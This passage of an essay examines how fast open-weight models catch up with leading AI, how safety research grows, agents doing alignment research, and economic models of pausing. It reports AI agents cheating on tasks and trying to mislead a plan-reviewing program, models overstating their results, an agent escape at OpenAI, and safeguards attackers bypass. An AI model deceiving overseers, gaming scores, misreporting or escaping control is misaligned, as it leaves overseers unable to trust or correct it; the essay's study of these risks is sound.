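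- A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks started a clock when a closed model first passed a given score and stopped it when an open-weight model did.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights came out to the first public closed model that scored at least as well on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
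|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
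| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 64 days on release, 93 days by 3 December |

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported results that placed V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI, which chose its benchmarks in advance, found a gap of eight months. Developers can tune a model to public tests, either deliberately or by training on similar tasks. Lambert thinks Chinese companies can keep up wherever someone can build a practice environment that resembles the test, and that they care slightly more about scores because they want to appear close behind the leaders. He also calls their models "genuinely strong".

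The private figures may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. The makers of closed models have also had more access to a few of the private tests, which would make their models look better.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka's lag figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model, so a lag quoted just after a strong release will look short.

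All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes public, but its developer has it earlier. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April for a limited group of users, and in June released Claude Fable 5, which was about as capable. At that level of capability, other groups were therefore about three and a half months further behind Anthropic's staff than behind its ordinary customers.

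The hacking results are the most useful for safety because they measure a dangerous ability directly. UK AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and one of 4 to 7 months in July 2026. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Other dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, may spread at a different speed.

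### Kimi K3 and the price of catching up

Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading public American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it lagged the most capable models at hacking. In 41 tests involving known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. scaling01 estimated that its general ability was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's.

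Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 and far more than any earlier open-weight model. Even heavily compressed, at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 44 high-end consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A company or a government can rent the hardware to run such a model, but most hobbyists cannot.

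Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best AI from a year earlier, or sometimes more recently. A capability therefore reaches organisations that can rent a large cluster first, and people with a gaming computer some months later.

How widely a capability spreads depends on how many groups can afford it, as well as how soon others catch up with the leaders. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks about five months after Opus came out. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28, a roughly 45-fold drop in the price of the same result.

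Building a leading model is still very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Few groups can afford to build one, but once a group releases a model's weights, everyone else pays only to run or adapt it. A count like Baum's, which covers AGI projects, misses most of the people who then have the capability.

Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, and these have many users. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate Chinese models' share of all use, because most people who use Claude, for example, probably don't access it through OpenRouter.

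### What fits into four months

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a leader's model on 1 January, and on the same day a researcher finds a method that makes it safe. If open-weight models lag the leader by four months, one with the same capability comes out on 1 May. Before then, somebody has to test the method, publish it and persuade the other developers to adopt it.

If the method has to be applied during training, the deadline is earlier. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough length for a training run, so the other developers would have to start using the method by 1 February. That leaves January for testing the method, publishing it and persuading them to adopt it. An eight-month lag would leave five months. The researcher could start sooner if the leader had the model privately for some time before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

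The early argument assumed much longer steps. In the example of a safety theory that takes ten successive two-year steps, the whole theory takes 60 times as long as the four-month lag. Researchers who started a single step when a capability appeared would finish it 20 months after open-weight models gained that capability. With steps that long, Yudkowsky is right that the theory has to exist before the dangerous machine does. If Amodei is right that much of the work requires studying capable models, some of it cannot start until those models exist, and the lag is a large part of the time available.

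Anthropic has already tried to use a lag of this kind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offered strong capabilities of the same kind, with safeguards that attackers could usually bypass. Fasano and colleagues work for one of Z.ai's competitors, but CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 as highly capable at hacking.

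Five months was long enough to find many flaws because separate teams can search thousands of programs at once. Programmers already know how to repair most of these flaws, but the repairs still have to reach users. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after its developers had published the fixes but before they had shipped them. A five-month head start is much less useful for safety work that depends on a series of new ideas, each building on the last.

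### Why the lag might change

Recent trends conflict on whether the leaders' advantage is shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is the time a person would take. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed models, but the length of task they could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla promotes open software and would welcome this result. By contrast, scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's index never meet, and Anthropic's scores have risen faster than those of any Chinese developer.

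The best reason to expect a longer lag is that leaders can use their strongest models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to them. They also have more computing power to run those models. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The gap could then widen even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. Rivals also can't train on the outputs of a model that is only used inside the company that built it.

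Catching up is easier than discovering something new, because the leader's success shows everyone else what to aim for. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then the others work out the key advances and close the gap. This happened with reasoning models and again with models that act as agents. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027. By early November, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5, which is roughly equal to Mythos Preview, on Artificial Analysis's index, though the projection used Epoch AI's index.

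Followers can most easily copy what they can see and use, so the lag behind public products could stay at a few months while the lag behind models that companies keep private grows. The open-weight lag also depends on who releases weights. Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of moving towards closed models, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek-R1. If the main Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, capability could keep spreading between companies at the same speed, but far fewer people would be able to download capable models.

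## How fast safety research grows and what it produces

At the end of 2016, the four largest technical groups had about fourteen safety researchers between them. If a leading developer's capabilities spread to other groups within months, so few researchers could get little done before that happens. The field is now many times larger, but most of its work is quite different from the mathematical theory the Singularity Institute had in mind.

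### Counting the researchers

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Including people in policy, governance and advocacy, the total was about 1,100, up from 400. He listed 70 technical organisations, including a few that had closed, and estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He called the results an "intuitive guess".

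The technical total is probably too low. McAleese counted 40 researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader found these figures surprisingly small, and another put DeepMind's team above 40. McAleese agreed that he might have missed company staff who work on safety only part of the time. His method also misses university researchers who study safety outside groups known for it. A third reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that he might still be missing a third to a half of the field, which would put the technical total for 2025 at 900 to 1,200. The non-technical total may be too high, since it includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre, which studies many other questions about AI.

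The growth rate is less certain than the total. McAleese fitted a curve to his data and found that the number of technical researchers grew by 21% a year and the number of organisations by 24%. But he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in every year since 2010, although it had only three or four at the end of 2016. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. One reader recalled that at most 30 people were working on extreme risks from AI in 2015. Growth from 30 to 600 in ten years is about 35% a year.

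Another reader estimated that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If the number of safety researchers grows by 35% a year, their share of all AI researchers stays about the same, but if it grows by 21%, their share shrinks by roughly a tenth each year.

A company can add safety work much faster than the field as a whole can. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The field would take three years to grow that much at 21% a year. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of its agents' escape in July. It warned that the measure is a rough guide to where researchers direct their effort. Companies can also cut this work quickly, as OpenAI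 did when it disbanded its long-term alignment team in 2024.

### From theory to testing

Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share was 1.5% in 2023, within the 1 to 3% that Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues gave in *Science*, and had risen fourfold by 2025.

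The number of safety papers doubled every year on average, growing far faster than McAleese's count of researchers. If each of the 1,282 papers had five authors, his 600 researchers would have had to co-author an average of more than ten papers each to account for all of them, so many of the authors must be people he did not count. The number of safety papers also rose partly because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2020.

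These numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva's main argument is that safety research neglects racial harm, and the study deliberately defines safety narrowly, focusing on highly capable systems, misuse and loss of control. An earlier study, which also counted general work on making models reliable, had classified 1,882 of the same papers as safety. Silva's first screening classified only 27% of those as safety.

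The subjects of the papers changed even more than their number. The table gives Silva's shares, with approximate numbers of papers calculated from them.

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | 56% (19 papers) | 33% (417 papers) |
| Attacking, testing, defending and constraining models | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (about 770 papers) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6 papers) | 0.6% (8 papers) |
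| Other subjects, such as human oversight and policy | 9% (3 papers) | 7% (about 90 papers) |

Agent foundations, the study of how an idealised agent should reason, choose and keep its goals, is the closest successor to Friendly AI theory. Its share of the papers Silva counted fell sharply because other areas grew while the number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same. Silva points out that the 2020 share is unstable because each of that year's 34 papers shifts it by about three percentage points. Silva left out preprints, journals and workshops, where theorists may publish more of their work.

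McAleese's list gives a similar picture. In 2025 it has three active groups working on agent foundations, with eight people in total. MIRI appears twice, as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation that began the same year.

Most of the newer work is easy to divide among teams. One team can look for prompts that make a model give dangerous answers while fifty others test defences, without waiting for anyone to prove a theorem. Silva's largest group also includes alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Almost 94% of all the safety papers rely on automated measurements. Extra money and people clearly help with this kind of research, so Yudkowsky's description of safety work as a long chain of insights no longer fits most of what the field does.

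Yudkowsky could still be right about what the problem requires. Researchers may have chosen work that divides well because it gives quick results, and made almost no progress since 2013 on the difficult theory that has to be developed step by step. Whether he is right depends on whether correcting the failures people can observe today will keep a much more capable system safe, and counting papers cannot settle that question. The published work offers little evidence on it, since only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Companies publish some research on these subjects outside the conferences, but the gap is still large.

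### The time left

The number of researchers doubles in 3.6 years if it grows by 21% a year, and in 3.2 years if it grows by 24%. If the field had 600 technical researchers in autumn 2025, it would have about 920 by the end of 2027 at 21% growth, and fewer than 1,200 even at 35%.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a researcher who joins the field now will have about a year to become useful, and there won't be time for the field to double or for even one of the two-year steps in the earlier example.

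The forecast has changed too quickly to treat as a firm deadline. A little earlier, even the member of the group who expected this kind of AI soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. But companies have similar plans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. It reports that the company already has the equivalent of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

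Some direct evidence suggests that capability progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) discuss OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed collection of the company's own code. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as a model gets better at predicting what comes next. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The faster rate is based on less than a year of models from one company, and better prediction does not translate directly into better research. But during nine months of capability progress at the new rate, the safety field McAleese describes would grow by only about 15%.

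Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gives a reason to expect a longer wait. Epoch AI, where Owen works, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports also overstated the results. AI this weak at invention can still save researchers a great deal of time, so progress may speed up well before AI can replace the best researchers.

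### Agents as safety researchers

Safety research can now grow by using AI agents as well as by hiring people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception under pressure, and obedience to "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

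Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If an untrained model gets 60% on a test and the trained one gets 80%, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five tests, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This makes it hard to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single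 test.

For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced misbehaviour in most of the longer conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a final check.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each on a method of their own. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

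That result is less decisive than it sounds, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and was probably partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

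Even so, each agent cost only about $4 an hour, excluding the computing for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher would earn in eight hours. Money can now buy a great deal of this kind of safety work almost immediately, whereas in 2013 Yudkowsky thought it could do little to speed up Friendly AI research.

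In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This result bears on whether each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and good results on ten known problems do not rule out other problems.

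Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases were harmless, such as submitting the same model again in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that an agent more intent on high scores might manipulate the tests or tamper with the scoring, which would be harder to catch.

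### Problems without a score

Agents can work through 150 ideas only if they can quickly find out which are good. Public tests already exist for many common failures, and people previously spent much of their time running experiments and checking results. Measurable work is also safer to automate, because a mistaken method usually scores badly. When the only check is a person's opinion, an agent's error can go unnoticed.

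The failures that worry Yudkowsky's circle most are the hardest to score. Some may appear only in models more capable than any that exist, so nobody has written a test for them. Others may appear only after an agent has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took a week instead of half an hour, five agents would need 30 weeks to test 150 ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Long experiments add a new kind of serial work, because researchers need each result before they know what to try next.

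Researchers also have to decide which problems deserve attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models do this. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored clearly better than the other, then asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each pair.

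The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even 60% could be mostly luck. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Strong general ability therefore does not seem to guarantee good judgement on these questions.

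People also find this difficult. Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement with each other was only 53%. Baig and colleagues raised it to 77% by using the revised scores, keeping only strongly held opinions and choosing pairs with a wide gap in score. The test therefore leaves out the proposals that divide experts most, which may include some of the most important ones. Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so part of its weakness may come from how the test presents the proposals.

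Chen and colleagues' agents did no better in thirty runs that began with a human researcher's idea than in runs where they chose their own direction, so poor judgement was not holding them back. An agent can recover from a bad first idea when a test can score it in half an hour, but it needs good judgement from the start to plan a month-long experiment or decide whether a whole line of safety research is worth pursuing.

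AI models have a similar weakness in other research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers people later published in the same four fields. The models took up the same tasks and general methods but rarely found the specific approaches researchers later used. Expert reviewers rated proposals without knowing which came from AI, and the AI proposals lagged most on chance of success and least on presentation. Capability researchers therefore cannot hand over all their decisions to AI either, but they can run an experiment and see whether a number improves more often than safety researchers can.

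### The same tools speed up capability

Agents that can write code, run experiments and find errors can help with both safety research and AI development. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, EconoTimes reported. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

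Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. People still make most of the important decisions. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents produced, and that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company hopes to use an automated researcher for alignment as well, but wrote that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

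A small difference in how much agents speed up safety and capability research can change which finishes first. Suppose a safety method needs four years of work and a dangerous capability needs five, so the safety method would be ready a year ahead. If agents make safety research twice as fast and capability research three times as fast, the method takes two years and the capability takes 20 months. The safety method is then ready four months too late.

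Developers can now correct such an imbalance more easily, because a company can move thousands of AI agents from one task to another in a day, while a capability researcher may need months to become good at safety work. The agents would help most with problems that have good tests, so people would have to work on new tests and on the questions that nobody knows how to score.

### How much of a model people can understand

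Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, is the largest subject in Silva's collection, with 761 papers. It addresses Yudkowsky's 2008 complaint that nobody can see how neural networks reach their decisions. A complete explanation of a model might let researchers check its goals directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour. That would come closer than anything else in current research to the assurance that Friendly AI theory was supposed to give.

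In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team gave up fully explaining models' mechanisms as its main aim. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this had proved difficult. The team will concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

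This is good evidence that full understanding will not come soon, since few groups have had more people or better access to leading models. It is weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible, because a team that expects very capable AI within a few years has reason to drop any project that might take ten years. The team's 18 months end in mid-2028, a few months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

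## Models of what extra time is worth

A team that gives up on fully explaining AI models because the work might take ten years would choose differently if it were sure of having that long. But extra time makes people safer only if researchers learn things that still work on later models, and people live with some danger while they wait. Writers first argued about when safety work is best done, and more recently economists have tried to calculate what a delay is worth.

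### When to do the work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether an hour of work against a distant danger is worth more now or later. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that another danger was worse, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done decades ahead could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

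Other kinds of work, such as changing course and training, help more the earlier they happen. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord therefore suggested building a movement first, then gathering money, skills and influence usable for many purposes, and leaving most of the specialist research until last. He also considered Yudkowsky's reason for starting early, that some research has to pass through many stages in order. He was least certain of this factor, because the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

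One reader replied that a movement needs real research to form around, since people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk about it. Ord had partly allowed for this, noting that early results can win a subject academic respect. The field's history supports both of them. MIRI's early mathematics had little to do with the systems that companies later built, but the early institutes drew in many people. Ord's timetable has held up less well. He expected to have 25 to 35 years, based on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050.

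Robin Hanson wanted to put off nearly all of the work. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he argued that people have usually learned to control a technology by studying how it behaves in practice, and that money invested now would pay for much more analysis later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he had compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field of research on nuclear war. He said a field is worth building only when the time left is about as long as the time it takes to build one. He also worried that after years of early warnings, the public would ignore later ones.

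Hanson made an exception for AI that arrives suddenly and without warning. If such a leap were equally likely in any year and two centuries away on average, the chance of it next year would be half a percent, which he agreed would be high enough to justify acting. But he thought that a sudden leap was unlikely and that AI was at least a century away.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that uncertainty about the date is reason enough to start early. Work planned for 25 years from now is useless if the danger comes in ten. Ord estimated that savings might pay for twice as much work after two or three decades. If there is an even chance that dangerous AI arrives first, saving the money does not increase the expected amount of useful work. By Hanson's own test, the case for waiting mostly no longer holds. Researchers have capable systems to study, and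 the time left may be no longer than it takes to build a research field.

### State risk and step risk

Deciding whether to slow capability work for safety is harder than deciding when to start safety work. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote four linked papers in November 2026 on whether to slow down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one company's progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months.

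Gan uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk is the danger of keeping a model of a given ability in use for a month, since each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk is the danger of training a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan assumes that step risk depends on how much capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. A company that slows down spends more months at each level of capability, which adds state risk and leaves total step risk unchanged. A company that pauses runs no step risk during the pause but still bears the state risk of its current model.

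Safety research reduces both. Gan writes the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not yet happened, as

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state risk per month at the current capability, *k* is the step risk per unit of capability gained, and *v* is the speed at which capability rises. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard of the current model and every later one. The hazard summed over the whole period is the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

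### What a year buys

Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 75% if the company works at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Suppose the company instead pauses capability work for a year at the start, keeps safety research at its usual 5% of computing power, and then resumes at the original pace. The year adds about 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by 0.356. The cumulative hazard falls to 0.493 and the probability to 39%. Using the existing model during the year adds 0.018 to the hazard, which brings the probability to 40%. The addition is small because early models are not very dangerous in this scenario, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

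The 40% is an assumption, however, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would have this effect. The figures of 18 months, 75% and 40% come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offers them "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. In that paper, the 40% applies to rules under which outside assessors limit each company's risk, and Gan applied it to a pause instead. Gan acknowledges this and calls the numbers judgements, not estimates.

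Gan's equations are more useful for showing how the value of time depends on what researchers can do with it. The table shows the probability of catastrophe, calculated with these equations, for longer pauses at the start and for cases where researchers learn less from safety research than Gan assumes. Without a pause, the probability is 75%.

| Length of pause | Safety research as productive as Gan assumes | Half as productive | A tenth as productive | Nothing learned |
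|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 57% | 72% | 76% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% | 69% | 76% |
| 3 years | 8% | 29% | 66% | 77% |
| 5 years | 3% | 14% | 61% | 78% |

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The first column is consistent with both views, since two years remove most of the risk but getting it below 5% takes about four. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, five years reduce the risk less than one year does in the first column. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so we don't know which column applies.

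Extra computing power can replace time only to a limited extent in Gan's scenario. Half of normal safety learning needs no computing power of its own, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Raising safety research's share of the company's computers from 5% to 100% therefore makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. This limit is a milder form of Yudkowsky's claim that safety work is hard to divide.

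It also limits what regulators can promise. Suppose they want to keep the hazard for the whole industry below about 4.9% a month. For three companies, that is close to a limit of 1% each, which the AI Futures Project gives as an example. Without safety knowledge, the last model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve its danger nearly six times. With every computer on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in all. If rivals leave the company a year to spare, it has at most 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could keep both the limit and the deadline.

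Gan stops counting danger once AI beats top experts at everything, assuming that a system still under control at that point could help align its successors. In the original argument for Friendly AI, the worst danger begins with systems that can improve themselves beyond human ability. If danger continues past Gan's cutoff, the probabilities in the table are too low, and safety knowledge gained earlier becomes more valuable.

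### When delay adds danger

In the simplest case, shown in the last column of the table, safety research achieves nothing and a pause only adds months of state risk. An early pause adds little risk, but slowing down later can add much more. Gan tests a rule that requires companies to do their capability research with models that are 21 months old. In this case, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because it slows progress most when the models in use are already dangerous.

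Delay can be harmful even when researchers do learn. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a paper mainly about rival companies, describes a case in which training new models is safe and models in use are equally dangerous at every level of capability. Slower development then adds months of exposure without making any of the existing months safer. Delay is most valuable when it lets researchers learn more before a model much more dangerous than the present one arrives.

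In the main scenario, a one-month pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.117. Later pauses help less, and a pause that begins after month 15.9 of the 18 raises the risk. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little future danger is left for new knowledge to reduce.

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when more capable AI systems could help with alignment. Gan tests a version of this idea by assuming that safety research triples in productivity as models improve. The best time for a year-long pause is still the start of the scenario. It moves to month 9.2 only if half of what researchers learn early also stops working on later models. Even then, pausing at the start is only slightly worse, lowering the risk by 45 points instead of 48. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate software engineering, so it does not test Amodei's view that a pause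 in 2023 would have taught researchers little.

Gan's warning about late pauses depends on the company still using its newest model. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the AI Futures Project wants the company to withdraw that model until it has a remedy. Going back to an older model would avoid much of the state risk, as long as nobody had stolen the newer one and it had not escaped. A late pause could therefore be much safer than Gan's figures suggest if the company also withdrew the model.

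### Growing computing power

A company that cuts capability research may lose less speed than regulators expect. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that buys no more computers and halves the share it uses for capability research, from 50% to 25%. If speed were proportional to computing power, work that would have taken 18 months would take 36. But extra computers help less and less, so Gan assumes speed grows with the square root of computing power. Half the computers then give 71% of the speed, and the work takes 25.5 months.

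Gan also assumes that the company keeps buying computers, doubling its total every six months. After six months, a quarter of its computers equals half of what it had at the start. The company finishes in 22.1 months, only 4.1 months late. A rule that fixes the share of computing power for capability research therefore delays AI much less than it appears to, unless the permitted share is very small or keeps falling.

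The same growth weakens an agreement between countries to pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a follower six months behind the leader. At first the follower gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same while both collect more computers. After two years of this, a follower that secretly resumed work could reach the leader's level in 5.7 months. The leader would have less time to detect this and respond, so it would need to monitor the follower more closely.

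In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Different assumptions about each country's costs and benefits would change these dates, but monitoring would still eventually cost more than the agreement is worth. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year international pause. Limiting the number of new chips as well as the training of new models would slow the decline in the agreement's net value, though it would also give inspectors more to check.

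Another concern is hardware overhang, the possibility that computers bought during a pause will make progress unusually fast once the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for a year at the start and then returns half its computers to capability research needs about 11 months for work that would have taken 18, so the pause delays the final system by only about five months.

Gan finds that this speed can even help. If step risk depends only on how far capability rises, a faster climb means fewer months with each dangerous model. An early year-long pause then lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, though a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. But training each new model is probably more dangerous when testers have less time to study the previous one, so the rush after a pause could undo some or all of the pause's benefit.

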